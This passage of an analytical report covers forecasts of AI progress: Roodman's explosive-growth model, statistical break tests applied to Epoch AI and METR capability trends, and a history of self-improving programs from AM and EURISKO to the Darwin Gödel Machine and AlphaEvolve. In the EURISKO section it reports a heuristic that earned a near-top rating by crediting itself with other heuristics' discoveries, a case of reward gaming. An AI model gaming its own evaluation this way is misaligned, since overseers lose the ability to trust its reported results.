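
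### Explosion by the middle of the century

When the simulation starts from output in 2019, the median date at which the economy becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of plus or minus 16 years. The probability that it never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69. Roodman had hoped that randomness would make an explosion possible but not inevitable, but it made almost no difference.

The tiny probability is less informative than it looks, because with the fitted parameters the economy can only explode or decay towards nothing. Growth can't settle at 2% a year, as many economists expect it to. Depreciation outweighs reinvestment only when yearly output is below about $70 million, roughly a millionth of the 2019 level, so the 1 in 10^69 is essentially the probability that bad luck ruins the world economy before it explodes.

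The explosion date also depends on the model's growth rate of 7% a year, about twice the actual average of 3.5% between 2010 and 2019. With B at 0.55 and growth at 7%, a hyperbolic curve without noise reaches infinity in 1 ÷ (0.55 × 0.07), or about 26 years, close to the model's median. With growth at 3.5% and the same B, it takes about 52 years, which moves the explosion to around 2071. The model's rate is higher because it is calculated from the size of the economy, without using recent growth.

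### Surprises in both directions

Simulated histories from the fitted model resemble the real one, and actual output mostly stays between their 40th and 60th percentiles. This is a weak test, because the model was fitted to the same data, and because histories that start in 10,000 BCE spread out so much that even the band between those percentiles is wide.

Roodman therefore ran a harder test. He fitted the model only to data up to 1700, simulated many paths to 1820, and found that actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of those paths. He repeated this for other dates from 1600 to 2019, each time using only earlier data. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used to fit the model then included the growth before 1820 and 1870 respectively. Output was at a low percentile for all four dates from 1990 onwards.

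If the model were right, the percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and a high one would not change the chance that the next is high. Three in a row would all be above the 90th percentile only one time in a thousand. A formal test on the model fitted to all the data also gives evidence that the errors come in runs (p = 0.007).

The growth rates show the same pattern. The middle column gives the rate that the preferred fit implies for an economy of the size at the start of each period:

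| Period | Growth in the fitted model | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1820–1870 | 0.6% a year | 0.8% a year |
| 1870–1913 | 0.7% a year | 2.1% a year |
| 1960–1970 | 2.2% a year | 5.0% a year |
| 1990–2000 | 4.2% a year | 3.1% a year |
| 2010–2019 | 6.2% a year | 3.6% a year |

The model includes feedback but still underestimates growth during the industrial revolution, when growth sped up much more than the size of the economy implied. It then overestimates growth in the later period, when the economy kept getting larger but growth stopped speeding up. One likely reason for this change is the shift to smaller families, which also ended the acceleration in population growth.

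A forecaster who used such a model would therefore have been wrong in the same direction for decades at a time. Adding a feedback term to a noise model doesn't solve the problem of a changing mechanism, because the strength of the feedback can change too.

### The price of a 20% year

The choice of data also strongly affects the odds of a jump. Roodman prefers to use only one observation per decade after 1950, plus 2019. In yearly data, output tends to swing around a trend, so a good year is often followed by a weaker one, which can make the feedback look weaker than it is. Using yearly data lowers B from 0.55 to 0.43 and moves the median explosion from 2047 to 2073.

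With the preferred parameters, the world economy has a roughly one in eight chance of growing by at least 20% in a single year, starting from 2019. These parameters imply expected growth of about 7%, with a volatility of about 10 percentage points. The parameters from yearly data imply expected growth of 4.4% and a volatility of under 5 points, which lowers the chance to about one in 750. In the yearly data since 1950, the world economy never grew by more than about 7% in a year.

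The first figure is clearly far too high. The same parameters imply that world output falls in about one year out of four, but it fell only once between 1950 and 2019, after the financial crisis. He designed the model for growth over centuries, though, and fitted this version to data from whole decades. Anyone who adapts it to price a one-year jump must choose how often to sample the data, and here that choice changes the price by a factor of nearly a hundred.

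### What the 16 years leave out

The range of plus or minus 16 years comes from the standard error of the median date, so it covers uncertainty about the parameters but not random variation in future growth. Even if the preferred parameters were exactly right, the paper's formulas would put 95% of explosions between about 2038 and 2062. The paper's charts of simulated paths include both sources of uncertainty.

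Neither allows for the possibility that the equation is wrong, and Roodman makes this clear in a footnote to his essay. A standard error measures how much the estimates would vary if new data came from the same equation, so it can't show how often the world would follow a different one.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that some growth laws lie between exponential growth and growth to infinity at a finite date. For example, the growth rate could be proportional to the logarithm of output. Each tenfold rise in output would then add the same number of percentage points to the growth rate, instead of multiplying it by about 3.6 as in the preferred fit. Growth would keep speeding up, but output would never become infinite.

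Roodman's paper firmly rejects constant exponential growth as an explanation of the data, but that test doesn't compare his equation with any of these intermediate laws. Such a law would probably change the odds for next year very little, but it would cut the odds of an explosion by 2100 from near certainty to zero.

In a larger simulation without noise, he adds natural resources that renew slowly and that production uses up. The extra resources bring the explosion forward by about a thousand years, but as output takes off, the resources run out and output collapses. He concludes that the infinities are best read as a sign that the human economy is unstable, not as a forecast for 2047, and that AI is the most plausible cause of another explosion.

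### Fitting such a model to AI progress

Almost everything that matters for the world economy's growth over thousands of years comes from within it. People, tools and ideas all depend on earlier output, so it is reasonable to relate growth to output alone. AI companies, by contrast, have received rapidly growing amounts of money, compute and staff from the rest of the economy. If a forecaster fitted the equation to AI scores alone, the estimate of B would include the effect of those inputs. The forecaster would need separate figures for researchers and compute, preferably from periods in which these inputs didn't all grow together.

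The forecaster would also need a measure with a true zero, such as dollars or algorithmic efficiency, because Y^B doesn't make sense without one. The ECI has no true zero, so adding 100 to every score would change the fit without changing anything about AI. The simpler rule used earlier, in which each ECI point adds b points to the next year's expected gain, avoids this problem.

Even b would be hard to estimate from a short record. Suppose the ECI rises by about 15 points a year with a known volatility of 5, and there is no feedback. The 95% margin of error on b is about plus or minus 0.8 after two years of data, 0.2 after five and 0.07 after ten. With b at 0.2, the drift would grow by a fifth every year and more than double in four years, yet five years of data could barely distinguish this from no feedback. More frequent scores would help little, because estimating b requires comparing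 progress at low and high levels of capability, and monthly data don't make those levels any further apart.

Errors in the benchmark scores would also hide some of the feedback, as the swings in the yearly economic data do. If a benchmark happens to overstate one AI model's ability, the level looks too high and the next gain looks too small. The growth model would therefore need one noise term for progress and another for measurement.

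Testing the method on artificial data first would be sensible. Roodman simulated histories with a known B and the same number and relative spacing of observations as the real series, then checked whether his method recovered that value. The estimates were centred on the true value with a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for an older method that adds noise to each growth rate separately. But each of those histories contained 36 observations and covered an enormous range of output. An artificial AI series would have to be as short and noisy as the real AI series, with inputs that grow as quickly.

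Until the record is longer, a forecaster would have to get most of the information about B from other sources. With human researchers and compute fixed, B for algorithmic efficiency is E − 1, so the forecaster could use the estimates of returns to research and of AI's effect on productivity. Those estimates allow both positive and negative values of B, and a few years of scores would do little to narrow the range. The odds of an explosion would therefore mostly reflect the probability the forecaster had already given to E being above 1.

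## Testing for a change in the growth rate

A few years of AI scores are not enough to measure feedback, but they may be enough to show whether the drift has changed. Economists have been developing tests for this since 1960, and several research groups have applied such tests to AI progress. Most found that progress sped up during 2024. How much this should change the price of a jump depends on how reliable the tests are and what caused the speed-up.

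### Finding a break in a trend

The economist Gregory Chow's 1960 test applies when a researcher already has a date in mind, such as the launch of a new kind of AI model. The researcher fits one straight line to the whole series, then two separate lines to the scores before and after the date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because both could simply copy the single line. The test therefore measures whether they fit better by more than chance would produce:

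F = [(S₀ − S₁) ÷ k] ÷ [S₁ ÷ (n − 2k)].

Here S₀ is the sum of squared errors around the single line, S₁ is the sum around the two lines, n is the number of scores, and k is the number of parameters in each line, which is 2. Suppose there are 20 scores, S₀ is 100, and S₁ is 60. F is then 5.3. With normal, independent noise and no break, F would exceed 3.6 only 5% of the time, so this looks like a real change.

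That conclusion fails if the researcher picked the date by looking at the data. Richard Quandt suggested calculating F for every possible date and taking the largest value, and Donald Andrews worked out in 1993 how large that value has to be to count as significant. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true rate is lower, but the threshold still has to rise. For long series without a trend, it rises from 3.0 to about 5.9 when the researcher searches the middle 70% of the dates, so an F of 5.3 would no longer be enough.

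Short series with a trend need their own thresholds, which researchers usually find by simulation. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems' judgement about experiments with that of human experts, tests for a break at every release date with at least three models on each side. In one of its two measures, the trend changes at the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in December 2025. In the other, F peaks on the same date at 7.2, above Andrews's threshold of 5.9. But simulations without a break produce a peak at least that high 12% of the time (p = 0.12), so the paper keeps a single trend for that measure.

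Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method to several breaks. Their procedure calculates the errors for every possible segment of the series once, then finds the combination of segments with the smallest total error. It adds another break only if the fit improves by more than chance would explain. Each segment needs enough data to fit its own line, so a series of 17 scores with at least five in each segment can have at most two breaks.

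All these tests assume that the trend is straight between breaks, so a smooth bend can look like a break. Splitting a parabola in the middle and fitting a line to each half removes 94% of the squared error left by a single line, even though the parabola has no break. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) proves that if the true trend is a steadily accelerating curve, Andrews's test will almost certainly report a break once the series is long enough. This matters a great deal for AI because a significant result rules out a constant drift but can't distinguish a growth-rate change from feedback.

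### Regime-switching models

A break test gives no probability of another break. James Hamilton's Markov-switching model, published in 1989, does. In a simple version, the series moves at random between states, each with its own drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ(s) + n(t),

where s is the current state. Transition probabilities give the chance of moving from each state to the others in the next period. Nobody observes the state directly, so the model uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each state is from the scores so far.

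Hamilton applied his model to American output from the early 1950s to 1984. He estimated that output grew by about 1.2% a quarter in one state and shrank by about 0.4% a quarter in the other. The economy had a 90% chance of staying in the growing state from one quarter to the next and a 76% chance of staying in the shrinking one. Expansions therefore lasted about ten quarters on average, and recessions about four.

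The method worked because the data contained several recessions. A model of this kind learns each state's drift from the time the series has spent in that state, so it can't estimate the drift of a state that has never occurred. Suppose a forecaster guesses that AI progress has a 2% chance of entering a new, faster state next year. With a volatility of 5 ECI points, the price of a 45-point year depends almost entirely on the new state's drift:

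| Drift in the new state | Contribution to the price of a 45-point year |
|---|---|
| 30 points a year | about 1 in 37,000 |
| 45 points a year | 1 in 100 |
| 60 points a year | about 1 in 50 |

Past scores supply neither the 2% nor the drift.

Robin Hanson tried to get around this by using a much longer history. *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) describes two million years of world output as a succession of three growth modes. Output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and would double every 6.3 years under industry alone. The world economy still grows more slowly than that because, in his model, it is a mixture of farming and industry. Each new mode was about 140 to 250 times as fast as the one before. After another change of that size, output would double about every two weeks.

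This lets a forecaster estimate the missing drift, but from only two transitions. Someone in 1700 who knew Hanson's figures for hunting and farming would have had just one ratio. It would have predicted a doubling time of 3.7 years for the next mode, surprisingly close to Hanson's 6.3 years for industry. However, Hanson chose the modes after seeing the whole record, and the next ratio may not be similar. Roodman's feedback equation offers another way to describe this history, generating both slow and fast growth with constant parameters. A break test would probably find breaks in that smooth curve too.

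### The break of April 2024

The best-known break in AI progress comes from Epoch AI, which analysed the ECI from December 2021 to December 2025. It took the 17 scores that set a new record and, for each of 5,000 possible dates, fitted two lines that met at that date. The best fit put the bend on 8 April 2024, with scores rising 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it.

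Epoch AI compared this model with a single line using AIC and BIC, two measures of fit that adjust for the number of parameters. The bend scored better on both, but the difference in BIC was only moderate evidence, implying that the data were about 5.7 times as probable under the bend as under the single line. When Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the data, the bend had the better BIC about 80% of the time. The 90% ranges were 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. In an earlier test, Ho and colleagues also dated the break to April 2024. They estimated a speed-up of 1.95 times, just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold for an acceleration.

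These comparisons treat the errors as independent scatter around a line. A random walk can move away from any line by chance, which can look like a break. With a volatility of 5 points a year, the average gain has a standard error of 3.3 points a year before April 2024 and 3.9 afterwards. The two rates differ by 7 points a year, with a standard error of about 5. If the drift had not changed, a difference at least that large, in either direction, would occur about one time in six, even if Epoch AI had fixed the date in advance. The evidence for a break is therefore weakest under the random walk, which seems the most natural model for a technology.

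The slope before the break also depends heavily on where the series starts. In the data that Epoch AI used, the record rose from 125.8 with GPT-4 in March 2023 to only 127.3 with GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. Most of the earlier growth came before GPT-4:

| Starting model | Score | Average gain up to April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher, December 2021 | 104.0 | 9.9 points a year |
| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | 118.6 | 4.2 points a year |
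| GPT-4, March 2023 | 125.8 | 1.4 points a year |

A forecaster who started with GPT-4 would conclude that progress had sped up about elevenfold, while one who started with Gopher would conclude that it had sped up by a factor of about 1.6. Between Gopher and GPT-4, the record rose by 17 points a year, slightly faster than after April 2024. So GPT-4 could have been an outlier that other models took a year to catch up with, in which case the speedup in 2024 was partly a return to the earlier pace.

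The early scores are too uncertain to settle this. The uncertainty interval for Gopher runs from 82 to 110, and for GPT-4 from 115 to 133. Epoch AI advises caution about scores from before 2023 and says that leaving them out doesn't change its conclusions much. The conclusion that growth sped up holds without them, because the earlier period then looks even slower, but the size of the speed-up is much less certain.

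### METR's doubling times

METR's time horizons sped up at around the same time. When Epoch AI applied a similar method to them, it found a speed-up of 40% in October 2024. METR reports separate doubling times for different starting dates, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives them for both its old and new sets of tasks:

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
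|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The figures in the top row are the same partly because METR reused the oldest models' scores instead of retesting them. Among newer models, changing the tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the trend between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks are probably drawn from a slightly different range of difficulty. It gives a 95% range of 107 to 161 days for the period since 2023, but no range for the period since 2024.

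A later start gives a shorter doubling time. Either a break in 2024 or a steady upward bend would produce this pattern, so the table doesn't distinguish between them. The shortest doubling time is also based on the fewest models. According to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, METR's original suggestion that progress had sped up in 2024 relied on only six data points.

METR published these figures before correcting a measurement error in March 2026. Poleg, whose website tracks METR's results file, gives doubling times of about 188 days for the whole record and 129 days since 2023, using data up to April 2026, so the correction and the newer models changed the trends only slightly. The next few years of data may be less informative, because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

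### Eight curves and four measures

A break model can beat a straight line simply because the true trend is a curve. Epoch AI's first analysis didn't test this, but Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did. It compared eight curves:

| Curve | Formula or description |
|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt |
| Reasoning split | one line for reasoning models, another for the rest |
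| Line with at most one bend | BIC decides whether to include the bend |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b ÷ (t₀ − t) |

Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering.

Epoch AI fitted these curves to the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. Because the time horizons are in logarithms, the exponential in the table represents much faster growth in the time horizon itself than a steady doubling.

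Epoch AI compared the curves using expanding windows. It fitted each curve to the scores available by a certain date, measured how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. Farmer and Lafond ran similar hindcasts on other technologies. Only errors on later scores count, so fitting noise in the earlier scores doesn't give a flexible curve an advantage. Epoch AI also tried four ways of preparing the data, since a company that releases many small upgrades can otherwise appear to be improving faster, and its main conclusions held in all four.

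The reasoning split predicted best across the ECI, the time horizons and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate. The hyperbola didn't predict best overall, but the records are so short that this is only weak evidence against it. METR found that an exponential fitted its own data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola did, but few of the models from the faster period existed by then.

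On WeirdML V2, the straight line did best. Epoch AI suggests that this benchmark suits the new models less well because it gives them only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It also has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so the test might have missed a change. The three measures that showed faster progress focus on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can train their models intensively. Progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

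The winning model also shows the limit of regime-switching models, because its reasoning split describes what happened well but nobody could have fitted it before the change. The first ECI forecasts in the test used data up to June 2024, and the first reasoning models came out that September, so a forecaster in June had no scores to estimate the second line from.

The distinction between reasoning and non-reasoning models doesn't fully explain the change either. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, non-reasoning models improved by an average of 6 points a year, compared with 14 for reasoning models. But after a nearly flat year, non-reasoning models also began to improve faster. Their record rose from 127.6 in April 2024 to 137.6 in February 2025, a rate of about 11 points a year. Epoch AI notes that companies made several changes within a few months, including using more compute to answer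 each question and more reinforcement learning.

The reasoning models' head start is easier to see. In September 2024, their trend line was already nearly 5 points above the other trend line, equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. The change in 2024 therefore combined a small jump with a faster trend, much as AI Impacts found sharp changes of pace alongside jumps in older technologies.

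### Do the measures share an artefact?

Agreement between three measures would be strong evidence if their errors had separate causes. But *General capability* suggests that the ECI and METR's time horizon may both have started rising faster because the tests changed as the models did.

The ECI includes many new benchmarks from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Their slopes are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks, so their scores respond more sharply to small differences between models. If the index increasingly measures the skills that reasoning models are best at, it will overstate how much those models have improved in general.

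METR's tests combine very short tasks with longer ones that require many steps. Suppose a model's chance of getting each step right rises from 90% to 95%. Its success rate on one-step tasks rises by 5 percentage points, but on 20-step tasks it rises from 12% to 36%. Steady improvement can therefore make scores rise faster once models move from the short tasks to the long ones. In METR's data, the bend comes at about the point where models had mastered the short tasks, in 2024.

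The essay calls this explanation far from conclusive. The WeirdML V2 result fits it, since a single benchmark with a gentler slope shouldn't show a bend, but the result fits Epoch AI's explanation equally well. A better test would give old and new models the same set of tasks, chosen so that a given gain in ability raises scores by the same amount at every level. If the bend disappeared, the agreement between the two measures would be weak evidence of a change in the growth rate.

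In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam gives a different reason to doubt that these trends apply outside benchmarks. He points to OpenAI's data on its own research tasks, where the time horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend suggests. Data from those few months can't show whether real work sped up in 2024, but it is a reason to be careful about assuming that a break in benchmark scores extends to anything else.

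### Acceleration depends on the scale

Even with perfect measurements, whether progress has accelerated depends on the units. *General capability* gives a time horizon of 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. Measured in minutes, this increase is larger than all earlier progress combined, but on a logarithmic scale it is a little over one doubling, and AI's time horizon had already doubled many times.

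The ECI has the same problem, though less obviously. If a point above 127 represented about half as much ability as a point below it, the bend in 2024 would disappear. The benchmark scores can't easily rule this out, because the spacing of the points comes from the S-shaped curve that the index assumes. Another forum post, *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, recommends tracking specific milestones and comparing examples of models' work side by side instead of relying on a single number.

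This is a serious objection to the claim that AI's "true" ability accelerated, but a weaker one to a price for a 45-point year. Such a year is defined in ECI points, so its odds depend on the drift in those points, whatever they mean. The forecaster only has to keep the scale fixed. Judging how dangerous a 45-point year would be, however, does require knowing what the points mean.

Some comparisons don't depend on how the scale is spaced. In December 2024, o1 scored 142.7 on the ECI, while the best non-reasoning model of the time, released six days earlier, scored 135.2. Stretching or compressing the scale changes the size of the gap but not which model is ahead. The evidence that reasoning models brought an improvement, at least on these benchmarks, is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular change in the growth rate.

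### What changed in 2024

The speed-up came too early for automated research to be a plausible main cause. The likely causes were new training methods and higher spending, and people were responsible for both. By METR's original estimates, GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) had a time horizon of about seven minutes, and o1-preview (September 2024) had one of 22 minutes. Systems that failed half of the tasks that take people 22 minutes could help with research, but they could hardly have taken it over.

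The pace since then also looks more like a change in the growth rate than feedback. Epoch AI found that the ECI record rose in a roughly straight line from September 2024 to June 2026, whereas strong feedback would have made it rise faster and faster. But less than two years of data can't rule out moderate feedback, and the growing difficulty of making progress could have offset its effect.

The faster trend may not last either. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* links it to reinforcement learning, as Kokotajlo does, and predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a large share of companies' compute. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) treats reasoning as a second component of ability that levels off as the first does. Its model forecasts a plateau soon unless there is another breakthrough of similar size.

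The plateau is an assumption of that model, as the paper acknowledges. METR also warns that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The ECI had not plateaued by June 2026, when the record was 162.5, about 6 points higher than in February. Still, the disagreement shows that a break is weak evidence of what follows, since the same change in 2024 is compatible with both a lasting faster trend and a temporary burst.

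The break supports part of the critics' argument. If it is real, a new mechanism nearly doubled the drift within the short history of the ECI, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that the drift is fixed. But the break isn't evidence for the more specific claim that AI systems are speeding up their own development.

The possible break in the growth rate also raises the estimated probability of a jump surprisingly little. A two-state model fitted to this history would have drifts of about 8 and 15 points a year. Even if AI stays in the faster state, a 45-point year has a one-in-a-billion chance with normally distributed noise and a volatility of 5 points. The chance is higher if the drift can change at random. A change of 7 points in about four years corresponds to typical movements of 3.5 points a year, which makes the chance of a 45-point year about one in 2 million next year and one in 1,600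 in the fifth year. But one uncertain break is a very weak basis for estimating how much the drift moves.

There may have been a second break in October 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic have since advanced about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. This result depends on which models are counted. With only the public ones, he says, someone could still argue that Anthropic's Mythos model was an outlier, a one-time step up rather than a change in the growth rate. The unreleased models point to a faster trend. METR thinks AI's help with research probably caused most of the speed-up, but a break test could not support that conclusion without evidence about how the company does its research.

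## Self-improving programs that produced ordinary gains

Since the 1970s, researchers have built programs that improve themselves. Several made real discoveries, and one won a national games championship twice, but none set off an acceleration. A forecaster might start with this record to estimate how often self-improvement leads to an acceleration. How useful the record is depends on what each program could change about itself and why its gains levelled off.

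### AM and EURISKO

AM (Automated Mathematician) was Douglas Lenat's doctoral project at Stanford, finished in 1976. It started with 115 concepts from set theory and a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, about what to explore next. AM repeatedly altered and combined its concepts, keeping those that its heuristics rated as interesting. It got from sets to whole numbers, multiplication and divisors, according to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984). One heuristic was to look for extreme cases, which led AM to numbers with only two divisors, the primes.

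After about 200 discoveries, AM began to produce nonsense, such as numbers that are both odd and even. The share of good ideas among its new concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. AM could add concepts but not heuristics, and Lenat suspected that heuristics written for sets worked poorly in number theory. He added some new heuristics himself, but they raised the share of good ideas only slightly.

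His next program, EURISKO, stored heuristics in the same form as other concepts, so it could use heuristics to improve heuristics. According to Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983), the program could also change parts of its own code, the way it organised its knowledge, and the procedure that chose its next task, but changes to that procedure always caused bugs.

EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which players spend an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Most players in the 1981 US championship brought about 20 ships with enormous guns. EURISKO had spent much of its 1,300 hours of computing time on simulated battles, drawing new design rules from the results. Its fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons, won. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again with a fleet of mostly fast, unarmoured ships.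 Some of its heuristics still applied under the new rules, including one that the best design is usually nearly, but not quite, extreme. Johnson reports that the organisers then threatened to end the tournament if EURISKO won a third time.

Lenat contributed much to these wins and gave himself 60% of the credit. He typed in 146 concepts about the game and checked the program about every 12 hours, deleting bad heuristics and rewarding good ones. Much of what EURISKO found was also specific to the game's rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced its size to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101.

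EURISKO did less well in older fields. In about 500 hours on mathematics, it considered a thousand new concepts and found 11 valuable heuristics, but no powerful ones specific to set theory or number theory. Its edits to its own code were occasionally improvements, but most were useless or harmful. One new heuristic earned nearly the highest possible rating by listing itself as a discoverer of other heuristics' successful ideas. Lenat eventually had to protect a small part of the program from modification.

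### Why AM's luck ran out

Lenat later decided that AM had worked partly by luck. It stored each concept as a short program in the language LISP, which has close ties to mathematics. The definition of "a set of sets" took only a few lines, and replacing "set" with "list" produced another meaningful concept. But as AM's concepts became more complex, their definitions grew to half a page, and a random change to code that long rarely produces anything useful.

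Heuristics were harder still, because some of their parts took up more than a page. EURISKO began to find good ones only after Lenat and his colleagues had spent years splitting heuristics into small, labelled pieces, which cut the average piece from 60 lines of code to 3. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown also emphasise the form in which a program stores its ideas, and admit that learning new heuristics was much harder than it had first seemed. EURISKO also created about one new type of label itself for every seven heuristics it found.

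Good heuristics helped EURISKO find others, so it had a real feedback loop. But new heuristics became harder to find, and the loop was too weak to make up for that. People did much of the work that made the search easier again.

This explanation comes from the programs' creator, and it needed more independent testing. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had run follow-up studies to explain its successes and failures. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) credits Lenat with an unusual effort to explain and fix AM's problems, but notes that no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed.

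### Architecture search and the random baseline

Neural architecture search automates the choice of a neural network's layers and connections. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google used one network to design others. They trained each design to classify small images and used its accuracy as the reward for the first network. The search covered 12,800 designs and used 800 graphics processors for about four weeks. The best design had an error rate of 3.65%, only 0.09 percentage points below that of the best comparable human design.

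The designer learned from its rewards, but it couldn't change its own architecture or the way it learned. A better image classifier also didn't make it a better designer, so there was no feedback loop. In 2018, a team that included Zoph and Le, rather than the designer itself, found a way to cut the computation needed about a thousandfold by letting candidate networks share what they had learned in training.

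Later comparisons raised doubts about how much the search itself contributed. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that choosing designs at random, with the same sharing, did about as well as leading search methods. *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (2020) found that leading methods did no better than random choice on average. People had already limited the options to mostly good designs, which left little room for a search method to improve on random choice.

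### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine comes much closer to improving itself. It is a coding agent (a language model with tools for reading, writing and running code) that rewrites its own code. It is partly named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested each new version on programming tasks instead (*Darwin Gödel Machine*, 2025).

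Every version that can still edit code goes into an archive. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring versions with high scores and few offspring. The parent examines its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. Over 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix problems in real software, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The gains were smaller when the original agent made all the modifications, which suggests the improved agents were also better at improving agents.

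This feedback is real, but it could change only the tools and instructions around the language model. The model that made the modifications, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not change, nor did the rules for choosing parents. Eighty rounds are too few to show exactly where the gains would have stopped, but the model's abilities limited them.

The starting agent was also deliberately simple. In October 2024, Anthropic reported a SWE-bench score of 49% for the same model with an agent its staff had built. The tests were not identical, but the Darwin Gödel Machine seems to have roughly matched what people had already achieved. Claude Sonnet 4, a new model that Anthropic released in May 2025, scored about 73%.

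### AlphaEvolve and the arithmetic of a small part

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for better programs in any area where a computer can score the results. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the process. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. Language models propose changes to the code, the evaluator scores them, and the models next revise the best working programs.

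One of these programs was a kernel used to train Google's Gemini models. A kernel is a small piece of code that performs heavy calculations. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so faster training could lead to a better AlphaEvolve. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reports a 23% speed-up of the kernel, but Google DeepMind says Gemini's total training time fell by only 1%.

A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 1 − 1 ÷ 1.23, or about 19%, less time. If it accounts for a share p of the whole training run, then

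total time saved = p × 19%.

A total saving of 1% therefore implies that p is about 5%, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have cut training time by only about 5%. This is Amdahl's law again, with the rest of the training run in place of the human share of research.

The effect on capability is tiny. Cunningham and colleagues assign 6.5 ECI points to a 2.7-fold rise in efficiency, so a 1% saving in training time is worth about 0.07 points, or less than two days of progress at 14 points a year. Halving training time would take 69 such savings, nearly all from other parts of the process. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule computing jobs, which recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. Both gains are valuable to a company of Google's size, but neither would be visible in a capability trend.

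### Cunningham and Shetty's apple tree

Cunningham and Shetty, both at METR, compare the possible improvements to an algorithm to apples on a tree. An AI agent is like a robot that picks cheaply and quickly but reaches only the low branches. People are slower but can reach the whole tree. The share of apples left is

λ × e^(−h−a) + (1 − λ) × e^(−h),

where λ is the share of all apples that grow within the robot's reach, and h and a are the amounts of human and robot effort, each multiplied by how quickly that effort finds apples.

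Suppose the robot can reach 30% of the apples (λ = 0.3) and people have already picked half the apples at every height. The robot can then pick at most another 15% of the original apples, leaving 35% on the tree however long it works. A second identical robot adds almost nothing. If robots find apples ten times as fast as people for the same money, switching back to people becomes the better use of money once the robots have picked about three-quarters of the apples they can reach. People then make progress at the same proportional rate as before.

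In this model, a new agent causes an outlier, whereas most other models of AI-assisted research predict a lasting rise in the drift. The two may be hard to tell apart if companies release better agents every few months, because a series of small jumps can look like a smooth, faster trend.

Some evidence fits the model well. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to the way he trained a small language model. About 20 of them worked, and together they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, by 11%. Karpathy said the gains were real and that he had missed them himself, but that they weren't groundbreaking research.

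A public competition to train a model as good as GPT-2 as quickly as possible provides similar evidence. Since May 2024, 77 successive records have cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4, an average cut of about 4.4% per record. Two records set with the help of AI systems cut the time by about 1% each, one by replacing slow loops with faster library code and the other by combining two operations. Muon, a training method invented by human competitors, cut it by 21%.

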